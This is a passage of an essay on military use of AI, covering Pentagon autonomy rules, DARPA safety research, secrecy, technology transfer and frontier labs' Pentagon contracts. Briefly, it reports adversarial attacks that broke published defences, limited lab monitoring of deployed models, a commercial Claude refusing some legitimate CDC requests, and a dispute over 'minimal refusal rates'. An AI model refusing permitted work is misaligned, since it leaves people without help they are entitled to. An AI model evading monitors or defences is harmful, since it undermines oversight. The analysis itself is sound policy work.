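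The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. No new version seems to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or did not release the revised text. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027.

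Congress may write some of the rules itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would put the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to intervene or stop a system, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, which the directive's critics have had little chance to study. The operational testing office would have more to do under the bill, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version would leave more decisions to the Pentagon.

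An annual review makes sense for such a fast-moving technology. But it also lets each defense secretary rewrite the rules, which could then change during the several years a contractor may need to develop a weapon. A law would be more stable, though it could become outdated sooner.

### Safety research that DARPA paid for

DARPA has funded a lot of research on making software and AI safer, mostly in the military sense of the word.

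High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012, was one of DARPA's clearest successes, though it did not involve machine learning. It used formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. *The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the teams rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and then for an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Attackers working for the programme started with control of the helicopter's camera software but could not reach its flight controls. The helicopter relied partly on seL4, an operating system kernel that Australian researchers had verified in 2009, so DARPA's contribution was largely to show that such proofs could protect a real aircraft.

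This method needs an exact specification, and nobody can write one for "recognise a tank", so DARPA had to try other approaches for systems that learn from data. Its Assured Autonomy programme funded ways to keep such systems safe while they run. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer and colleagues (2020) added monitors to a neural network that steered an aircraft along a taxiway, so that simpler, better understood software could take over when the network went wrong. The monitors kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network, but they depended on a clear definition of danger, such as leaving the taxiway. Danger is much harder to define for a model that ranks targets.

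The Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was meant to help users understand a system's decisions and judge when to trust it. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues (2021) report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but reading them took effort and could make people perform worse. Gunning and colleagues found no single kind of explanation that suited every user and task.

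In 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception to deal with deceptive inputs, such as a pattern on a vehicle that makes a vision program misidentify it. The programme produced shared tools for testing defences, but lasting defences were harder to find. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A more recent programme, SABER, is building a team to attack the military's own AI systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does.

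Two other programmes deal with values. In the Moment (2022) studied how to match an algorithm's choices in battlefield medicine to those of trusted human experts. ASIMOV (2024) aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system could handle it. Both try to make machines reflect the values of the military's people, so neither settles whether a developer may add limits the military has not chosen.

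Much of this work is useful to civilians, and some of it might not have been funded otherwise. Verified software, for example, can protect cars as well as helicopters. But DARPA mostly funded the kinds of safety that a commander would want, while research on refusals and hidden aims developed largely in the labs and with private money. This looks more like DARPA choosing topics than pressing researchers to care less about safety.

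### What aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons suggest

Armed forces can also be good at safety in practice. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting whoever knew most about an urgent problem make the decision, regardless of rank.

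*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells the story of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck of an aircraft carrier. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the ship diverted its airborne planes until the crew found it. The next day the commander praised the sailor in a formal ceremony. Few software companies would stop work so readily over one person's mistake, and a frontier lab could learn something from a military customer that does.

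Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this optimistic view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The records showed many near misses, although the absence of any accidental detonation had seemed to support the view. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

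Sagan argued that extra safety devices can prevent accidents but can also cause them by making a system more complicated. He also found that military organisations often failed to learn from near misses, because units had reasons to protect their reputations and secrecy kept outsiders from looking closely.

The two studies looked at different kinds of work. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and see at once when something goes wrong, whereas nuclear commands prepare for a war they hope never to fight. Drone crews who use the same AI tool daily may develop habits like those on a carrier. Such habits will be harder to develop with a model that helps choose targets, because it may take months to find out whether its advice was wrong, and by then its developer may have replaced it with a new version.

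### Can general-purpose models meet the standard?

Some critics think current models fall short of what defence engineers normally demand. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies are lowering the military's older, stricter safety standards by replacing established safety engineering with looser ideas of their own. In older fields such as nuclear power, engineers agree on how much risk is acceptable and then show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West want the same for general-purpose models in military use.

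*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why military AI is difficult to certify. A vision model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and repeated tuning for one test site can make it worse elsewhere. Engineers often can't tell why a model reached a decision, and its performance may decline after it enters service. Current certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and offer few measures for these problems. The paper proposes extra oversight wherever machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if the system only gives advice.

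These are strong reasons to distrust a model outside the conditions it was tested in. But a model might still pass for a narrower task, such as sorting maintenance records or flagging images for an analyst to check. In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

Officials answer that waiting is dangerous too. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The argument is convincing for a base under attack from cheap drones, where soldiers may die while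 engineers perfect a defence and any failure will be obvious. It's weaker for a model that recommends targets, since people can already do that work and a mistake may kill civilians before anyone notices.

Horowitz's point that armed forces don't want unreliable weapons is also somewhat persuasive, because a commander whose equipment fails may lose the battle. But commanders can act on that preference only if someone has measured how often the equipment fails, and the office that does this for major weapons now has about half its former staff.

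## Classification and limits on publication

Outsiders could make up for some of the testing capacity the Pentagon has lost, but only if they can see how military AI systems perform. Secrecy often prevents this, and it can also keep a developer's own staff from learning how their model behaves.

### How a developer's work becomes secret

A company needs a security clearance for its facilities before it can support classified projects. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Employees also need personal clearances and a "need to know" the information. A cleared engineer therefore can't discuss a classified fault with an uncleared colleague, even if that colleague trained the model and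 could explain the fault.

Classified work also runs on separate networks, where a developer may not see the questions users ask or the answers its model gives. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. With civilian customers, a developer can often study how people use a model. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

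Some funders require researchers to submit papers for review before publication. Other scientists may therefore see the results late, with parts missing, or not at all.

Export controls can stop a developer from sharing its work with foreigners, including those on its own staff. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign safety researchers on its staff could study its newest models. To comply, it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, and it complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The department ended the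 order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order came from a civilian department, so it wasn't a condition of military funding.

Finally, the Pentagon can withhold its contracts with AI companies. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress knew almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Legislators therefore can't tell what limits apply, or whether every company accepted the same ones. Journalists had to sue for the contract papers described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

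### The cryptography dispute

A dispute about cryptography, the science of codes, strongly influenced American universities' rules on secret research. In the 1970s academics made several major advances in the field, which was very important to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was planning a symposium on new encryption methods when it received a letter warning that the talks might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them in court. The government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) adds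 that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

When the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order. Davida could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The order included no reasons or end date, and he had no way to appeal it. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

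The NSA also took an interest in who paid for the research. In 1977 NSF had agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment. In 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. He warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they seek NSA funding instead. As their funder, the NSA would have had a strong interest in keeping their results secret.

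NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest anyway. But Adleman's award required him to let NSF review any results that might need classifying, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this clause, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and NSF negotiated milder wording.

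Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory NSA review but rejected it, partly because, without security clearances, they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They instead proposed that authors could voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still publish whatever the outcome. Davida, who was a member, dissented. He feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, and doubted that anyone could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful for real code systems.

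By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. This is a good record, but it doesn't include researchers who refused to take part or avoided the subject. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein points out that cryptography was unusually easy to manage this way, because a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year and an expert agency could read them. AI is a far larger field, so reviewing its papers would be much harder.

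### Directive 189

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, sponsored partly by the Pentagon, studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union and concluded that universities and open science played only a minor part. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel also found that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and eventually weaken American security.

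In September 1985, President Reagan's administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay open "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider whether to do so before it awards the money. The agency can also classify a project later, after a periodic review, but it can't withhold an unclassified paper just because an official finds it awkward.

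The directive makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export control laws. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in *Physics Today* that November, welcomed the directive as a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The Pentagon later reaffirmed the policy in a memorandum to the armed services, reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

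Directive 189 gives frontier labs little protection. They pay for most of their research themselves, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work and industrial development.

### Carnegie Mellon's publication rule

Universities also set their own limits. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) bars academic departments from doing "restricted research", which includes all classified research and any other research whose sponsor wants to delay publication by more than six months. A company that funds a department may take 30 days to remove its confidential information from a paper, and up to six months to protect inventions.

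The university exempts the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute, which are separate from its departments. The Pentagon sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, which works on software and cybersecurity, according to the US Department of Defense's *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute*. Professors can join restricted projects there as consultants or on formal leave from their departments.

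Carnegie Mellon doesn't count secret work towards promotion or let students use it for credit until the sponsor releases it. Nobody may make such work a condition of admission or financial aid. Each year a university council reviews the restricted contracts, including their sponsors and amounts, and reports to professors and students on their overall impact.

Other universities set different limits on classified research. The University of New Hampshire bans classified work on campus, according to its *Classified Work*. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* allows it if the work meets certain conditions, such as having academic merit.

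These rules protect publication but don't limit how much military money a university accepts, and Carnegie Mellon accepts a lot. A professor who publishes every result may still be working on a problem that a programme manager chose.

### What labs can see on classified networks

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't change or shut down a model once it is in use. A monitoring tool records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic's contract forbids certain uses, but the company has no technical means to enforce this. The Pentagon and cloud companies test a new version before it goes into service. Anthropic doesn't run or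 supervise those tests and only responds to feedback.

The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage its models, so the company had a reason to stress how little access it had. Anthropic also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). But the government did not contest these facts in the California case.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it provides its models for classified work only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems, including classifiers that flag particular kinds of use. It promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently whether the Pentagon respects its limits. That would be much more oversight than Anthropic has. But this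 is the company's own account from the time of signing, and there seems to be no public evidence of how well the arrangement works. OpenAI also doesn't explain what the cleared researchers may tell their uncleared colleagues.

A lab can learn from an incident only if someone reports it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem after learning of it. On a classified network, Anthropic would depend on the military to report such a fault, and the details might be too secret to share. The company told the court that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Those customers may well have been satisfied, but Anthropic would also have received only positive feedback if soldiers had not reported their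 complaints.

A lab can also take a risk by asking how the military uses its technology. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of the company's technology in a military operation, and the Pentagon later gave this as one reason for distrusting Anthropic. At a hearing in July, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the judge asked what the executive's question had been. The government's lawyer replied that the question was unsuitable for the public record, but said that the executive had questioned whether the use was right. The judge later found that the official record did not show whether the concern was about ethics or about Claude's ability to do the job. If the concern was about ability, the executive was showing the questioning attitude that a safety culture requires.

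The Pentagon's lawyer told the same hearing that officials can take a rifle apart to check it but can't look inside a frontier model that way. So the military doesn't know how a lab trained its model, and the lab may not know how soldiers use it. Scientific American reports that operators learn a model's quirks by trial and error, including which answers need a second look. Safety researchers could use what operators learn, but it may never reach them.

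### What outside evaluators learn

Anthropic says the American and British governments and several private organisations helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, for thousands of hours in total. Much less is public about tests of models for military use.

When four labs won Pentagon agreements in 2025, a reporter asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted their models. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes an official who mentioned "risk management practices" but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, said he had kept sensitive details secret in that job but thought he owed the public an explanation of how testing worked. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the reporter, and Anthropic gave no details of tests with the Pentagon. The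 office may have tested the models thoroughly, but outsiders could not tell. A year later, Warren was still asking what tests the Pentagon used to compare models.

Even unclassified tests can be hard to examine. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that provides generative AI to other parts of the Pentagon. When reporters requested the records, the laboratory sent page after page that was entirely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. The laboratory would not explain the purpose of the research. Readers can't tell from the redacted pages whether it was protecting the company's trade secrets, hiding an embarrassing result or being overcautious.

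Some of this secrecy has spread to the government's evaluation of civilian models. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for voluntary evaluations but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed only a handful of companies, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that others won't take part in a framework they know so little about. The White House also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop communicating with the public, according to KEYT, a local television station. Some officials would like to route testing through the NSA, which has the technical skill but is also a military intelligence agency with a long history of secrecy.

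### When secrecy is justified

Some secrets are worth keeping. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's monitoring. Prompts that military users enter during a war could reveal what American intelligence knows and where troops will go next. A test report might show an enemy how to paint a truck so that a vision model misses it. Publishing a weakness can do damage for a long time, because armed forces replace equipment slowly. In 1982 the United States was still using some code machines from shortly after the Second World War.

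Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who has criticised the military's use of commercial models, told DefenseScoop that if a model is trained on secret data, attackers may be able to extract that data from its answers. She was arguing for more testing before the military uses such models, but the risk is also a reason to limit who can query them.

Secrecy hides faults from people who could fix them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues could expose weak defences against deceptive inputs because the designers had published those defences. If the defences had been secret, an enemy might have found the flaws first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified funding can limit what university researchers publish and whom they work with. They expect governments that are unsure of a discovery's military value to restrict too much, especially since civilian and military AI have so much in common.

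Short of publishing everything, the Pentagon could show test results to cleared outside evaluators, or release failure rates without describing operations. Clearances would let the evaluators judge how much secrecy is necessary, which the Public Cryptography Study Group could not do. But they would still depend on the Pentagon for access, and the public would have to trust their account of what they saw.

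### Secrecy the labs chose for themselves

Frontier labs were secretive before they had large military contracts. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before its Pentagon agreement, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition as well as safety. Labs also have commercial reasons to guard their weights, which can limit the military's own oversight. Shanahan thought the government could do much more with a model if it had the weights, but Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share them.

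Military work mainly added secrecy about how customers use the models. A lab can show its trade secrets to an auditor who promises confidentiality, but it needs government permission to show anyone classified prompts.

It is harder to decide which contract terms should stay secret. Prices and technical details may be trade secrets, and some clauses could reveal military plans. But OpenAI published the surveillance and autonomous weapons clauses of its February agreement on its website, apparently without endangering any operation. The Pentagon could probably show Congress the equivalent clauses from its other agreements just as safely.

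## Moving AI between civilian and military use

Most of the AI that the Pentagon now offers its staff started as a commercial product. In the best-known transfers of earlier decades, researchers developed a technology with DARPA's money and then left to sell it to civilians. People, code, data and methods can all move between military and civilian use, but some carry more of the funder's influence than others. For example, code written for a military programme may keep its original design for years, while a researcher can change direction on the first day of a new job.

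### From DARPA projects to civilian products

James and Janet Baker built the DRAGON speech recogniser in DARPA's programme at Carnegie Mellon, but took 22 years to turn the idea into a popular product. After finishing their doctorates in 1975 they went to IBM, where their program could recognise 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode a single sentence. They thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler systems and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which soon gave up on speech recognition. They had few other options, and by 1982 they had founded their own company, Dragon Systems.

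According to the National Research Council, Dragon survived its early years on custom projects, government research contracts and products that made users pause between words. Some disabled people found these products useful, but few others wanted to dictate that way. From 1986 DARPA paid Dragon to work on the harder problem of recognizing a large vocabulary in continuous speech from any speaker. The company probably couldn't have financed this work from its early sales. In July 1997, after the disk-drive maker Seagate had bought a quarter of the company, Dragon launched NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

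The Bakers brought the use of hidden Markov models, and their skill in applying them, from Carnegie Mellon. They had become interested in speech at Rockefeller University, before they joined a DARPA project. IBM had also funded speech research for years and released a rival product only a month after Dragon's. Dictation software would therefore probably have reached the public without DARPA, though perhaps later, since IBM had also taken part in DARPA's speech programmes.

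Siri, Apple's phone assistant, came out of the Personalized Assistant that Learns, a programme DARPA began in 2003 under Anthony Tether. The research institute SRI led a team that built an office assistant called CALO, which could gather the documents for a meeting, transcribe the discussion and track what people had promised to do. Each year DARPA measured how much the system improved after a week of learning, and used the result to help decide whether to continue the work.

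Adam Cheyer, SRI's chief architect on CALO, also helped to develop Active Ontologies, a lighter toolkit for assembling AI programs. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI spent its own money on an assistant for the iPhone and set up a company, Siri, whose technology was based on Active Ontologies. A few weeks after the company released its app, Steve Jobs persuaded the founders to sell it to Apple. Both people and code moved to the company, but much of CALO did not, and DARPA had other versions made for military commanders.

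Cheyer tells this story in a sidebar to Brachman, Gunning and Burke's *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020). He writes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA, and links Siri to Apple's rise to become the most valuable company on the stock market, although people had many other reasons to buy an iPhone. He knows where the code came from, but his broader claims are harder to check. The article is not a neutral source, because Brachman headed the DARPA office that launched the programme, Gunning was a DARPA manager for it, and DARPA supported the article.

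Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in the 2005 desert race, contributed a similar sidebar. He recalls that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was in the crowd. A few years later Page persuaded him to start Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of Thrun's early team had competed in the races and brought what they had learned there. They included Michael Montemerlo, who had been in charge of the software in Stanford's car, and Chris Urmson, who had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in the urban contest. Thrun doesn't mention Google taking over any code, and he says Stanford's car was very different from what Waymo built later.

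DARPA had little control over these technologies once they moved to private companies. The companies did not need a military use for them, and private investors paid for most of the product development. The transfers would have been much harder if DARPA had classified the research, because researchers could not have taken what they knew to a civilian employer.

### Maven and commercial image recognition

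By 2017 technology companies were ahead of the Pentagon in image recognition. That year the Pentagon began Project Maven, a pilot in which leading companies developed AI to sift through drone and satellite footage, according to a Brennan Center report on the business of military AI. Google supplied image recognition software but withdrew after its employees protested.

The method was easier to transfer than the data. Ordinary photographs show few trucks from above, so a program trained on them needs a lot of labelled military footage before an analyst can rely on it.

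Other companies continued the work, and the pilot grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data analysis company, builds for the Pentagon. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, the system combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, flags possible targets, shows them to human analysts and passes on their decisions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery, handled the production of Maven's computer vision models. The Pentagon had first sought this work from companies.

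The system has also spread well beyond drone footage. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations, now uses it. Officials are finding new uses in logistics, supply chains and budgeting. A company that agrees to help with one military task may therefore see its product used for quite different ones a few years later.

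Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven included Anthropic's Claude and that American forces were using the system widely in operations against Iran. A Pentagon memo dated 9 March set out a plan to make Maven a "program of record", with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. According to the memo, this status would allow rigorous testing standards and clarify who was accountable for the system's performance. The Pentagon may have tested Maven in other ways earlier. But these improvements came late, because the military had already been using Maven for years, and the Pentagon credits it with supporting air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

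### Frontier models reach the armed forces

Frontier labs first offered their models to the armed forces mainly through defence contractors. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software. The next month OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was providing generative AI models through a service run by the contractor Ask Sage, and inside Maven and the department's other data platforms.

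A lab can enter the military market quickly by working through a contractor, which already has cleared staff, an approved network and military customers. The disadvantage is that the lab learns about its military users second-hand.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened an AI portal, GenAI.mil, to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Grok and ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The dispute over contract terms ended plans to add Claude. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an official said that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and that the Pentagon wanted people to be able to choose.

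Usage has grown fast, though perhaps not as fast as officials suggest. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The CDAO reported the same month that 1.6 million people had used the portal at least once in its first six months and had written tens of millions of prompts. That is at most about 60 prompts each, so most of them can't have been daily users. By September the portal had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

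### What the four companies agreed to build

The prototype agreements of 2025 gave the labs a direct relationship with the Pentagon. When OpenAI announced its agreement that June, it mostly described administrative uses, such as helping service members get health care and analysing purchasing data, and also mentioned cyber defence. The official notice, reproduced by HigherGov, was broader and covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

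The contract papers that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through its lawsuit run to more than 400 pages and cover all four companies. As Biddle reports, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decisions. The companies also agreed to:

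- give the Pentagon access to their best language models, and advise it on its AI strategy
- brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading
- take part in tabletop exercises, in which engineers and policy experts play through a realistic scenario with the military
- forecast the risks of coming models, so that the Pentagon would not be taken by surprise

Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use the technology.

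The government blacked out much of the text, so it is hard to say what the prototypes do. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers showed engineers working closely with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also thinks work on "autonomous systems" casts doubt on the limits the labs say they have set. The wording is broad enough to include weapons, but it could also describe a supply drone or a program that fills in purchase orders. A lab can work on such things while refusing to let its model fire a missile. The unredacted parts don't show which of these the companies built.

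Later versions of the agreements added more work, which the government also redacted. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands and in "warfighting support settings". Its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, where one would most likely appear.

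Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer, objects to the labs' risk forecasts. She told Biddle that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own product, and that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on speculative threats. These are fair reasons not to rely on the forecasts alone. But a developer knows its unreleased model better than anyone else does, so the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask for its forecast. Independent testers could then check the forecast, if the Pentagon let them.

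### How a commercial model becomes a military one

Before military staff can use a commercial model for sensitive work, the Pentagon has to approve the computers it runs on. The department sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The models on GenAI.mil run at Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive but unclassified information. The process can be slow even for a well-known product. Work on a suitable version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it did not launch until the end of August.

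This approval mainly concerns data security. It gives a commander good reason to think that an outsider can't read the prompts, but little evidence about whether the answers are correct. A busy officer could easily take "accredited" to mean that the system is both secure and accurate.

For classified work, the model also has to run on the Pentagon's separate networks. OpenAI's agreement is cloud-only, which keeps its models off "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The restriction makes such weapons less practical, because an enemy can jam a radio link, but a weapon with a working link could in principle take its instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI therefore also relies on its contract and its monitoring.

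Some military versions differ little from the civilian product. The Department of War describes ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Other versions are modified more. The 2025 agreements with all four labs provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and DefenseScoop later referred to early deployments of "military-tuned" models.

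A general-purpose model also becomes more useful when it has access to the military's own records. In June 2026 the Pentagon began connecting GenAI.mil to the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search engine for defence policy, starting with Gemini. Someone asking about travel rules may then get an answer based on the rules themselves. But the developer tested the model without those records. If the records are out of date or contradict each other, the combined system may fail in ways the original tests could not have caught, so someone has to test it again.

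Developers also get much less feedback from military users than from civilian ones. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promises not to use data from the portal to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI won't train its models on the data, but the company's wording seems to leave room for improving a version that only the government uses.

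The prototype agreements partly replace this lost feedback. They allow the Pentagon to give the labs benchmark datasets for military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". So the Pentagon can influence a lab's future models even if no military prompts enter the training data. As with Dragon and Waymo, much of the transfer happens when people share what they have learned with their colleagues, although security clearances restrict what they may pass on.

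There is little sign that news of the most serious failures reaches the labs this way. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the American forces that bombed a girls' school in Iran had used his company's tools, he said he didn't know.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested page in the released papers concerns how often a military model should refuse requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes. A model for military planners would have to answer at least some requests that the public version refuses.

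The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a document labelled "P00003", an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement. The deliverables it lists for OpenAI include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was labelled a draft.

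OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, says the document appears to be an earlier draft that the Pentagon proposed. He says OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and the signed agreement does not contain it.

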